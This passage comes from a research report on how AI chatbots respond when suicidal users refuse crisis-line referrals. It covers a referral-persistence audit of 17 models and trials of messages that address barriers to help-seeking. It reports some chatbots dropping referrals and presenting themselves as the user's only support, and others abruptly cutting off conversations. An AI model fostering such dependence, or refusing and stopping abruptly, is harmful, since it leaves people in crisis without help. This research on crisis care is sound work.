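2. Once the chatbot has made a referral, the user declines it. If the next reply still contains a referral, the user declines again, up to ten times. The refusals stay polite. Most say that the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot or doesn't want to talk to anyone else.
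3. After the first reply without a referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asks to talk about something else and sends ten messages about medieval history.

Each model received every opening message ten times, for a total of 17 × 15 × 10 = 2,550 conversations. A model's persistence is the number of refusals after which it still made a referral. A model that refers the user again after the first two refusals but not after the third scores 2. Nepal and colleagues defined a referral broadly, counting even a passing mention of 988 or advice to stay near another person.

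In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply contained a referral, nearly always to a specific service, and 73% of first replies also asked whether the user was safe. The users' opening messages were explicit, so this was an easier test than DistressBench, where many of the referrals were vague.

Models differed widely in how long they persisted with the referral after a user first refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average persistence, at 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 0.01. Eight models dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all models, 27% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Expensive flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

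All 17 models would probably satisfy a law that requires one referral, but some might not satisfy Oregon's, which requires more if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts.

The models persisted only a little longer when the danger was greater. They kept referring users to help through an average of 3.0 refusals after a wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to act. Claude Opus 5.5's average implies that, by the study's count, it dropped the referral at once in at least 48 of its 50 conversations about intent. Severity mattered more after the subject changed, when models returned to the referral in 40% of the conversations that began with a wish to be dead and 68% of those that began with intent.

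### Repeating a referral and asking about safety

A model can keep recommending a crisis line without ever asking whether the user is in danger, and it can ask about danger in every reply without mentioning a crisis line again. This table has some of the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Still referring after ten refusals (share of conversations) | Asked about safety while the user was refusing (share of replies) | Referred again after the change of subject (share of conversations) | Asked about safety after the change of subject (share of replies) |
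|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 50.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

In replies to refusals, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave referrals most often, and Claude Opus 5.5 asked the most safety questions. GPT-5.6 Luna gave referrals and asked safety questions, and in 97% of its replies it also advised the user to move anything dangerous out of reach, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

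When users refused the referral, Gemini made the same recommendation again in different words. The researchers found that no two of its 1,491 written replies to refusals were identical, so it was not returning fixed text from a safety filter.

The default ChatGPT model, which free users get, asked about safety in nearly every reply until the user brought up medieval history, then almost stopped asking. This is a weakness, although the model did well until then, because people who regret a disclosure often change the subject. Asking about suicide after every history question would be excessive, but checking once more later seems reasonable.

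### Taking the place of other help

Models that dropped the referral sooner were generally more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between how long a model persisted with the referral and how likely it was to present itself this way was −0.80, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. The correlation was still −0.74 when the researchers looked only at replies to the first refusal.

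In one conversation, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines for two countries. The user said they would rather keep talking to Claude, and it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety but did not mention outside help. Anthropic's own experts regard promises of unconditional availability as a fault.

The size of this correlation is less certain than the persistence scores. Grok 4.3 labeled the replies, which meant judging whether each one went beyond offering to continue and presented the chatbot as the support the user had. When three other models labeled a sample of 200 replies, they found this behavior in 15% to 28% of those they could process, while Grok 4.3 found it in 35% of the sample. Claude's ranking of the chatbots matched Grok's only moderately. Referrals are much easier to identify, and two judge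 models agreed on whether a reply contained one 98.6% of the time.

Newer models persisted less. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and the score fell in every pair. The two Claude pairs were already near zero and Gemini Flash stayed above nine, so most of the drop came from the two OpenAI pairs, where the score fell by about half. GPT-5.6 Sol was still making referrals after ten refusals in 55% of its conversations, and GPT-6 Sol in 26%.

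The study can't explain the decline, but it may be happening because developers are training models to be less pushy. Anthropic's tests check that Claude offers resources without being overbearing, and OpenAI has tried to reduce judgmental caveats. A model trained that way could learn to take the first "no" as final. Neither company has said that this happened.

Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help (2%) included a question about what was stopping them. This count slightly understates how often the replies addressed obstacles, because it excludes those that guessed at one and responded to it, for example by mentioning that a service was free and confidential. But these guesses can easily be wrong, and telling a user that a call is free does not help if they are avoiding it because they are afraid of the police.

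### What the audit leaves open

The study's most important limit is that Nepal and colleagues tested the models outside their apps, through a programming interface with no system prompt, classifier or banner. Anthropic's own tests found that the app's system prompt makes a large difference to Claude's responses, and the Claude and Gemini apps can still display a crisis line after the model has stopped mentioning it. The results therefore apply more directly to products that other companies build on these models without adding protections than to the apps themselves.

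The script also penalized models that asked a question before repeating the referral. If a chatbot responded to a user's first refusal of a crisis line with only sympathy and a question about whether they were in immediate danger, the simulated user changed the subject without answering. The model then scored zero for that conversation, even if it would have repeated the referral after an answer. The simulated user gave a vague answer only when a reply did nothing but ask about danger, which happened once in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 referred the user again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed, so it had not simply stopped making referrals. Leaving out the crisis line is still hard to defend when someone has just said they intend to die.

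Real users would also vary more. Some would explain why they refused, some would become more open to the referral, and some would close the app when Gemini recommended a crisis line for the sixth time. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral, and nobody else knows either.

### Why people say no

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence about people who confide in chatbots during a crisis. The researchers surveyed 53 American adults who had done so, recruited through the nonprofit Mental Health America, and asked each to describe one memorable occasion. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts, some of them clinicians and the rest advocates for particular communities.

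Among the respondents, 32% had no professional or friend to turn to at the time, including some whose therapists were unavailable outside office hours. Fear of being judged held back 33%, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One wanted to talk to "something that doesn't have to hold a burden," so a chatbot that refers this person to a friend is recommending what they are trying to avoid.

In 40% of cases, a conflict or loss involving another person had set off the crisis. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. Another was gay or transgender, had not come out, and lived among people hostile to LGBT people. General advice to talk to someone you trust is little help in either situation.

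More than half of the respondents had never tried a crisis line, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. None reported contacting one after the conversation they described, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One respondent became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," and went to sleep.

Zero out of 53 is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a random sample could produce that result if the true rate were about 5%. This sample was not random, it is unclear how many respondents had received a referral, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. Many respondents did take some other useful step after the conversation: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to someone they knew, and 22% used a way of coping that the chatbot had suggested. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have done the same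 anyway.

Some users also refuse because they distrust crisis services. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate study with the same numbers, 53 people surveyed and 16 interviewed, but its participants included both users and clinicians. One user avoided 988 for fear that the police would come, and recalled that the service had once checked their location. An opinion piece on Techdirt, *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, argues that women, people of color and LGBTQ+ people often distrust 988 for similar reasons. Some users would also distrust chatbots that alert others, and a post on the website Speaking of Suicide (2025) predicts that far fewer suicidal people would confide in such chatbots.

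People also turn down help when no chatbot is involved, and giving them a phone number does not remove the obstacles they face. *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* reports interviews with people who had attempted suicide while living with depression and alcohol problems. Most had known that help existed, but cost, poor access and relatives who dismissed them as attention seekers had put them off. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a review, found that stigma mostly reduces help-seeking, because people feel ashamed and fear how others will react.

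### Help negation

Psychologists use the term "help negation" for the finding that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Coralie Wilson and Frank Deane reported in 2010 that Australian university students with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from family, friends or professionals, and more inclined to seek no help at all. Hopelessness may be part of the reason, since people who believe nothing can help have little reason to call anyone.

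The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a systematic review, found more help-seeking among people who had suicidal thoughts or mental illness. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who is well has no reason to see a psychiatrist. Studies that count visits will therefore find more visits among people who are ill, even if illness also makes each visit harder to face. The participants' age may also help explain the difference.

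If help negation applies to chatbot users, those in the most danger will be the most likely to turn down the first referral. A chatbot that treats every refusal alike would then give up on the people it most needs to persuade. A chatbot should make more effort after a refusal when the user has disclosed intent than when they have described a bad day at work, but most of the models that Nepal and colleagues tested made only slightly more effort.

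### When the chatbot cuts the conversation off

Some chatbots respond to a crisis by refusing to continue. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that this can itself cause harm, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm." In their account, a user confides in a chatbot that seems warm and attentive, until a safety rule replaces its replies with a stock message. The user feels rejected or ashamed, becomes more distressed, and may be less willing to ask anyone for help again.

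Ni and Yang present thin evidence for this sequence. Their one case is an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote, from a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" before a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Otherwise, they argue by analogy with therapy. Therapists regard ending treatment without warning as abandonment, and research shows that a damaged relationship with the therapist needs repair. They acknowledge that their paper is conceptual and that researchers still have to measure how often the harm occurs and how bad it is. Ni founded an organization that works on AI in mental health.

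Interviews by Tang and colleagues support the first part of the account. One user felt shame when a chatbot called a topic inappropriate, and another said it was like losing a friend. A third mentioned that one drink had started to make them tired as they aged, and felt "infantilized" when the chatbot told them to see a doctor. However, only six users were interviewed, and the interviews don't establish that a cutoff made anyone more likely to attempt suicide.

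The survey by Tang and colleagues had more mixed results than the interviews. Participants rated examples of chatbots refusing to engage on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users averaged 3.6 and clinicians 4.1, both close to the midpoint of 4, although the examples came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Participants expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. One user who had been angry at the time later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend help. That user lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, which made the advice easier to follow.

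There is a good case for firm limits. The clinicians generally wanted chatbots to defer to human professionals in a crisis, because nobody can predict how a desperate person will interpret what a model writes. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside calls for absolute bans on encouraging harm or romanticizing suicide. Whiteside also describes instructions people share online for creating an AI "therapist" that must never refer them to anyone. People who use these instructions refuse referral before the conversation starts, and a chatbot that always honors that refusal will never suggest human help.

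Limiting what a chatbot says is different from ending the conversation, and separating the two resolves much of the disagreement. A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information or act as a therapist and still keep talking. Ni and Yang don't object to such limits, and Whiteside doesn't ask for chatbots to end conversations. Their arguments are much stronger against products that stop the conversation, such as Copilot and Character.AI, than against firm rules in general.

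### What a chatbot could do after a "no"

Researchers and clinicians have proposed several responses to a refusal, and hardly any have been through a proper test:

| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep talking, and watch for danger | Users' own accounts, without a comparison group |
| Ask what is stopping the user, and respond to that | Trials with trained people and with short automated exchanges, but apparently none in an open chatbot conversation |
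| End in stages, with explanations and choices | None |
| Connect the user to a crisis line and stay until someone answers | None for chatbots |

Companies that run companion chatbots have the strongest commercial reason to keep the chatbot in character. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion service Nomi, argues that people accept help from sources they trust, and that suddenly replacing the character with a hotline notice loses that trust. Techdirt agrees, and cites 30 Replika users who credited the chatbot with saving their lives. Those accounts should be taken seriously, but people whom a chatbot failed are less likely to have survived to answer a survey. Liao and colleagues found that companion apps seldom made any referral, so staying in character has often left users with nobody else to turn to.

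Asking about obstacles is the most promising of the four. It comes from gatekeeper training, which teaches people such as teachers and coaches to help someone who may be suicidal. In a well-known program called Question, Persuade, Refer, the trainee asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and connects them to it. Persuading mostly means finding out what stands in the way and working together to remove it.

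A chatbot could do this with one question. If the user is afraid of the police, it could explain that 988 rarely sends emergency services, without promising that it never does. If they can't face speaking, it could suggest texting. If they think their problems aren't serious enough, it could tell them that many lines take calls from people who are not at breaking point. One clinician in the study by Tang and colleagues would ask which of two services the user would rather try, because choosing restores some sense of control.

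Training people to do this has had modest results. In 2008, Peter Wyman and colleagues published a randomized trial of Question, Persuade, Refer in 32 American schools. Trained staff knew more and felt more capable a year later, but mainly those who had already been talking with students about distress became more likely to ask them about suicide. Chatbots have an advantage here because people already confide in them at all hours. Randomized trials have tested barrier reduction interventions, short automated exchanges in which a program asks why a person hesitates to use a crisis line and responds to the reason they give.

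It is easier to get people to agree to seek help than to get them to seek it. *Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* reports a trial of a prevention program for students. Their willingness to seek professional help held up better than in the comparison group, but the number who got help did not measurably change. A chatbot might likewise get more users to say they will call without more of them calling, so a trial would have to measure how many do.

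Ajmani and colleagues propose a gentler "bridge conversation" for people who aren't ready, in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. In Ni and Yang's more elaborate plan, the chatbot explains its limits before any crisis, acknowledges the user's feelings, says which rule has come into effect, offers two to four safe options, and checks that the user agrees with the next step. Their plan includes a "warm handoff", but in their example the chatbot only helps the user plan what to say to someone else, so the user still makes the contact alone.

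Both plans take time, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. Ajmani and colleagues warn that bridge conversations may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately. Ni and Yang want trials to check whether their staged ending prolongs dangerous conversations. Someone who intends to act tonight should get a crisis line in the first reply, before any discussion of obstacles.

Whiteside's proposal fits that situation better. The chatbot would offer to connect the user to 988 and share ways to reduce stress while they are on the line. This would be a real warm handoff, with some company during the wait. The chatbot should probably stop sending messages once a counselor answers, because reading its advice during the conversation could be distracting. Crisis lines would also need enough staff for the extra contacts, and Whiteside thinks chatbot companies should help pay.

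## Does showing someone a crisis line lead them to use it?

Most people who see a crisis line's number don't contact it, at least not straight away. Researchers have tried to change that by adding a short exchange that deals with people's reasons for holding back. In two randomized trials, this raised the number of people who said they had used a crisis service. In a third, which recorded clicks, it made no difference. The trials took place in a peer support app, on social media and on a crisis line's website. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this approach in a general-purpose chatbot.

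### The Koko trial

In 2017 Koko ran an app where anonymous users described stressful situations and helped each other see them differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a barrier reduction intervention on the app, which randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions at signup. The trial counted only the 1,580 who later wrote a post that Koko's classifiers flagged as a possible crisis. Human moderators decided the uncertain cases.

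All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 people in the control group then went on using the app as usual. The other 775 went through a few more steps:

1. A bot asked them to be honest about how likely they were to try the services.
2. Those who answered "very likely" (21.8%) went straight on, because the researchers thought it unethical to delay them.
3. The rest saw a menu of five reasons for not using a crisis service. The most common choices were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want the police to come (43%) or had thoughts that were too intense (31%).
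4. When they tapped a reason, the bot acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception in a few sentences. For example, it told people who feared the police that emergency visits follow fewer than 1% of calls.

Five hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Half of the replies came more than 11 hours after people saw the list.

| Said they had used a crisis service | Referral only | Referral and barrier reduction |
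|---|---|---|
| Share of those who replied | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Share of everyone in the group | 16.1% | 20.5% |

The second row counts people who didn't reply as not having used a service. In the first row, one more person used a service for every 11 who got the intervention, compared with one more for every 23 in the second. Among those who replied, the relative increase was 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 46%, so the true effect could be very small or twice the estimate.

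Almost 59% of participants never replied. Reassuringly, the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. But people at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, so the results are least informative about them.

Few people in either group said they had phoned anyone. In the intervention group, 5.2% named a suicide hotline, compared with 4.6% of the control group. More people named Crisis Text Line (18.5% and 14.4%), and many didn't specify which service they had used.

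The main weakness is that the researchers relied on what users told them. The same bot that had just encouraged people to use a service also asked whether they had done so, and some may have said yes to please it or to end the questions. About 30 false yes answers among the 325 people in the intervention group who replied would account for the whole difference between the groups.

Another result raises doubts about the answers. Some users had told Koko that it had misread their post and they weren't in crisis, yet 41% of those who later replied said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users had denied a real crisis. People may also have counted opening a link as "trying" a service. Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, which was a for-profit company at the time.

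### The trial on social media

Many social networks automatically show a crisis line to users who search for or post about suicide. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, compared that standard message with a one-minute exercise, known as a single-session intervention. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, say a trial of this kind found that a brief automated exchange could increase reported use of crisis resources.

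This supports the Koko result, but it is not independent evidence. Morris was a researcher on both studies, and both relied on reported use, which has the same weaknesses on social media as in an app.

### The Dutch trial

The Dutch national crisis line, 113, offers a self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people a month complete it. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line.

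Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, reports a trial that ran on this test for two months in 2022. It included visitors aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts, agreed to take part and did not say they were very likely to contact the line. All 1,222 participants first chose a reason why they might not want to talk to a counselor. Then 610 got a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counselors and someone who had sought help. The other 612 got the website's usual general advice. Both groups then saw the same two buttons, one to leave and one to contact the line.

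| | General advice | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the trial | 403 of 612 | 369 of 610 |
| Clicked through to the crisis line, of those who finished | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Clicked through, of everyone in the group | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Likelihood of contacting the line, out of 5, before and after | 2.40 → 2.55 | 2.41 → 2.78 |

The tailored message did not increase clicks, and the trial was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. The upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of about four percentage points, less than half the difference in the Koko trial. Results were similar for men and for people aged 40 to 70, whom the crisis line particularly wanted to reach.

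The message did make people say they were more likely to contact the line later. Because 113 is anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether they did. The prevention program for school students described earlier also affected willingness more clearly than behavior.

Dropout was lower than in the Koko trial but differed more between groups. In the group with tailored messages, 40% closed the page early, compared with 34% of the other group. The tailored version may just have taken longer to read. An analysis that used statistical estimates for the missing answers led to the same conclusion about clicks.

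### Why the Koko and Dutch results differ

The Dutch trial left out the people who were readiest to call, but this probably doesn't explain its result, because recruiting only reluctant people should have made an effect easier to see. In the Koko trial, the readiest people never saw the messages about barriers, so most of the effect probably came from reluctant users. If the control group had the same share of "very likely" users as the intervention group, and they used services at the same rate (69%), then about 32% of reluctant users in the control group reported using a service, compared with 43% of those who got the intervention.

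Where the researchers found participants may matter more. The Dutch participants had come to a crisis line's own website and taken a test about suicide, so they already knew the service existed and had some idea of what it did. Koko's users had come to talk to their peers, and a few facts about crisis lines may have been new to them.

The reasons people gave were also different. Koko's team left out the belief that one isn't really in danger, because a bot can't determine whether that belief is mistaken, and disputing it might seem dismissive. In the Dutch trial, the most common choice was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." That answer and a preference for solving the problem oneself accounted for 43% of the group with tailored messages. Persuading people that they deserve help is harder than correcting a false belief about the police.

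The trials also treated their control groups differently. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about what was stopping them, and only the reply varied. In the Koko trial, the control group was asked no question, so the benefit may have come from the question rather than the answer. Two other results fit this explanation. Koko users who explored a particular barrier, or a larger number of barriers, were no more likely to report using a service. And even with the general advice, about a third of the people who finished the Dutch trial clicked through to the line, compared with fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers who reach the contact page. That comparison is rough, because the trial attracted volunteers and made them choose between two buttons.

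A recorded click is more trustworthy than a user's own account, but it doesn't show that the user talked to a counselor. Click data also misses anyone who leaves the page and phones that evening. Koko gave people several hours to act, while the Dutch trial recorded what they did within minutes. The Dutch trial would have missed the effect if the message works slowly, and the Koko trial would have exaggerated it if the message mainly changes what people say they did.

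The two trials can't show which of these explanations is right. Asking about obstacles might help, but nobody has yet shown that it increases recorded contacts. Asking takes little effort, yet the models Nepal and colleagues tested rarely did it.

### Repeating the message, and a trial that ended early

Coppersmith and colleagues adapted Koko's exchange for people who report their mood on their phones several times a day. Their 74 participants were American adults with suicidal thoughts in the past week. When someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10, a tool called ResourceBot offered crisis services and responded to the person's reasons for not using them, at most once a day.

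Over two weeks, ResourceBot contacted 36 people a total of 221 times, and they responded 192 times. A follow-up survey an hour later asked whether they had used a crisis service. They answered 165 of these surveys, and no one reported using one.

The study had no control group, and its 165 answers came from about 35 people, so they were not independent. Even if one in twelve such people would use a crisis service after these prompts, a group of 35 would include no users about 5% of the time. An hour is also a short follow-up period. In separate daily surveys, three of the 74 participants reported using some kind of crisis resource, though only one clearly remembered calling a crisis line.

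A few sentences correcting misconceptions were unlikely to change the participants' doubts, some of which came from disappointing experiences with crisis lines. The 25 who had called one before rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average, and 49 of the 74 thought crisis lines wouldn't help them in future.

The app had a permanent list of crisis services. Fifty-nine participants opened it and selected a service almost 200 times in total. A developer who counted only those taps would have thought the list was very successful.

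Another trial could have tested the intervention on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans. FindATrial's *Using social media to help reduce suicide risk among servicemembers and veterans* gives a planned enrollment of 1,000, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* lists the trial as terminated with 29 participants. It ended in March 2025, and the researchers don't appear to have published results.

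Twenty-nine people were too few to settle the question. A trial needs about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Koko's. Koko's own trial was also somewhat small, with about 325 replies per group, and small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it. According to Syfrah (2023), RallyPoint's main outcome was what users reported after 24 hours, so even a full trial would have left doubts about whether they had made contact.

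### Search banners and advertisements

There is little evidence about what search engines' crisis banners achieve. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the US, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed banners in all four places, and Bing only in the US and the UK.

People who clicked on a crisis-line banner on Bing made further suicide-related searches about as often as people who didn't (39% and 40%). Later searches also didn't differ significantly between Google and Bing in the places where only Google had a banner. This suggests that banners don't drive people toward harmful material. But the researchers couldn't see phone calls, and people can dial the number without clicking, so they could have missed calls that the banners prompted.

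There are hints that banners increase calls. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2010 news report of 10% increases in certain instances. But a rise after a banner appears could have other causes, such as press coverage of the banner.

In their own first study, Onie and colleagues placed an advertisement for the American crisis line above Google's results for suicide-related searches. It ran for 16 days in 2019:

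| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Times the ad appeared | 16,505 | |
| Clicks on the ad | 664 | 4.0% |
| Calls to the crisis line | 101 | 15.2% |

The ad received one call for every 163 times it appeared, at a cost of about $14 a call. The researchers emphasize that this response rate is five times the average for commercial ads, but that is an odd comparison, since people searching for a way to end their lives have little in common with shoppers. Some of the 101 callers might have found the number without the ad, and the study had no comparison group to check this. Google's own crisis line banner probably appeared above the ad in many cases, so those callers would have scrolled past one crisis line before calling another.

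A second study, in Australia, randomized only which page people saw after clicking. Half got a general page and half got one designed for their age group. Among people who had searched for general signs of distress, 20% of those shown the age-specific page used it in a way the researchers considered helpful, compared with 24% of those shown the general page. "Helpful" included spending two minutes on the site, so these figures are weak evidence about contact with a crisis line. They do add to the evidence from the Netherlands that it is difficult to tailor a message effectively.

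The wording of the ad itself had a clearer effect. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, compared Australian ads that mentioned suicide with similar ones that didn't:

| What people had searched for | Clicked on the ad without the word | Clicked on the ad with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, such as loneliness or debt | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 3.5% | 4.9% |
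| Help for suicidal thoughts | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The word "suicide" put off people who hadn't mentioned it, while those looking for help with suicidal thoughts responded to it. The difference in the middle row could conceivably be due to chance. The two sets of ads also ran five months apart, so something else may have changed in between. Still, the pattern supports Google's decision to give Gemini a milder panel for users who seem distressed but not suicidal.

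### How many people act

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published how many users tap their crisis banners or how many reach a counselor. The closest figure from a chatbot comes from Wysa, which makes one for mental health. Its *AI detects 82% of mental health app users in crisis* reports that 2.4% of users who confirmed they were in crisis chose to call a helpline, although the app encouraged them repeatedly.

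The rates in these studies range from zero to almost 40%, even without any special message:

| Setting | What the researchers or company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Koko, referral only | Users who said they had tried a service, of those who replied | 39.8% |
| Dutch crisis line, general advice | Clicks through to the line, of those who finished | 35.7% |
| Koko, referral only | Users who said they had tried a service, of the whole group | 16.1% |
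| Wysa | Users who chose to call, after confirming a crisis | 2.4% |
| American search ad | Calls, per appearance of the ad | 0.6% |

Much of the variation comes from what each study counted. The top two figures exclude everyone who dropped out, while the search figure includes people who may never have noticed the ad. The studies also involved very different people. Rates tend to be lower when the measure is closer to an actual phone call.

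The difference affects how much demand crisis lines should plan for. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 43,000 people would contact crisis lines worldwide each week at a rate of 2.4%, and about 290,000 at 16.1%.

Consistent with these low rates, few of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed expected to use a crisis line, but 32 said they were often or always likely to turn to a chatbot. All 53 had already used a chatbot in a crisis, which makes the contrast larger than it would be among the public. These are still the users a crisis-line banner in a chatbot is meant to persuade.

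### Does contact make people feel better?

Like the American callers, callers in other countries have reported relief by the end of their calls. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 scoping review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, including services in the US, the UK, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine reported less suicidal distress after the calls, but they measured it in different ways, so there is no single figure for how much people improved.

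Some callers would have felt better anyway, but a 2013 trial by Madelyn Gould and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the conversation itself matters. The trial randomized the order in which American crisis centers got training in suicide intervention. By the end of their calls, people who spoke with trained counselors were less suicidal and more hopeful than those who spoke with untrained ones. The trial didn't compare calling with not calling, but its result is hard to explain if calls do nothing.

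### Do callers get further care?

Crisis lines also refer callers to longer-term care, and again some people drop out before they reach it. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 people who had called in 2006 and 2007, about two weeks after a counselor had referred them to some kind of help.

| Referral | Callers who followed it |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 41.9% |
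| Their current or previous mental health provider | 66.7% |
| A new mental health provider | 15.8% |

Some callers ignored the referral but found comparable care elsewhere, so 51.6% of those with a mental health referral used some mental health service after the call. That figure overstates the crisis line's effect, because many callers were already in treatment. Of those callers, 77% used a service afterwards, compared with 26% of those who weren't already in treatment. The call seldom led someone to start treatment, and we can't tell how many of those who did would have started without it.

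Only about half of the eligible callers took part in the study, and they may have been more motivated than the rest. The most common reasons participants gave for not using a mental health service were that the problem would pass or that they could handle it themselves. Dutch visitors gave similar reasons for not contacting a crisis line.

Few people who need treatment and have never had it are therefore likely to get it through a crisis line. Even if a chatbot persuaded one in six of them to call, and one in four of those callers then got care, only about one in 24 would end up in treatment. A call is still worthwhile if it helps someone get through a bad night.

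### Do crisis lines prevent deaths?

None of these trials of messages measured deaths, and none could have. Suppose one in 1,000 flagged users would die by suicide within a year, and a better message prevented a tenth of those deaths. A trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to find out who had died, which is impossible with anonymous users.

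Most of the older evidence compares suicide rates in places with and without crisis services, or before and after a service opened. Gould and colleagues describe a 1997 analysis in which David Lester combined 14 such studies. Many of the studies found no clear effect on their own, but together they suggested a small preventive effect. These comparisons are hard to interpret because towns that open a crisis center may differ in other ways, such as having better hospitals, and suicide rates rise and fall for many reasons. The same problem affects any simple comparison of American suicide rates before and after 988 launched.

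Crisis lines plausibly save lives, since they relieve distress when some callers are close to attempting suicide. But a developer can't estimate how many lives its banner has saved by multiplying the number of taps by an assumed benefit per tap, because the people who tap may already have been willing to get help.

### Safety plans

A safety plan has better evidence than a phone number alone, at least when a clinician helps write it. In a 2017 trial, Craig Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned 97 suicidal American soldiers to make either a crisis response plan, a short list similar to a safety plan, or a traditional promise not to harm themselves. Over six months, about 5% of those who made a plan attempted suicide, compared with 19% of those who made the promise. Because the trial was small, the size of that difference is very uncertain.

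A larger 2018 study by Barbara Stanley and colleagues followed 1,640 patients from emergency departments for American veterans. About 3% of those who got a safety plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behavior within six months, compared with 5% of those who got usual care. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the calls may have helped as much as the plan.

In 2021, Chani Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies with 3,536 participants and found that safety plans and similar interventions were associated with 43% less suicidal behavior but had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. This makes sense, because a plan is meant to give people something to do when they have suicidal thoughts, not to prevent the thoughts. A chatbot company that measured only how users felt after making a plan might therefore wrongly conclude that the plan hadn't worked.

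The American veterans' health system now widely uses safety plans. Dolan (2026) reports in *National rollout of a brief suicide prevention program for veterans* that patients at higher risk are more likely to complete one, especially where hospitals require it. This is the opposite of help negation, but unlike a banner, hospital staff can go through the plan with a patient.

Koko's tool, which Claude's banner offers, leaves out the clinician and the follow-up calls, and the studies above can't show how much of the benefit remains without them. Research on delivering plans online is still early. UIC College of Medicine describes a study of teenagers in which a version delivered by chat proved feasible and acceptable, and about 40% of participants no longer reported recent suicidal thoughts at follow-up. Since suicidal thoughts often ease with time, that figure means little without the control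 group's figure.

Offering the plan alongside a crisis line still seems sensible, because a user who has made one will already have the names and numbers in the next crisis, when searching for them would be hardest.

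## Which obstacles keep people from reaching care, and what removes them?

*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five Americans in crisis use 988. Messages meant to persuade people to call have had mixed results in trials. Another approach is to make getting help easier.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study why people miss out on public benefits they qualify for, call such obstacles "administrative burden". They distinguish learning costs (finding out what exists and which service fits), compliance costs (forms, phone calls, waits and fees) and psychological costs (stigma, or fear of what will happen next). This table gives the best measured effect for each obstacle:

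| Obstacle | What lowered it | Measured change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
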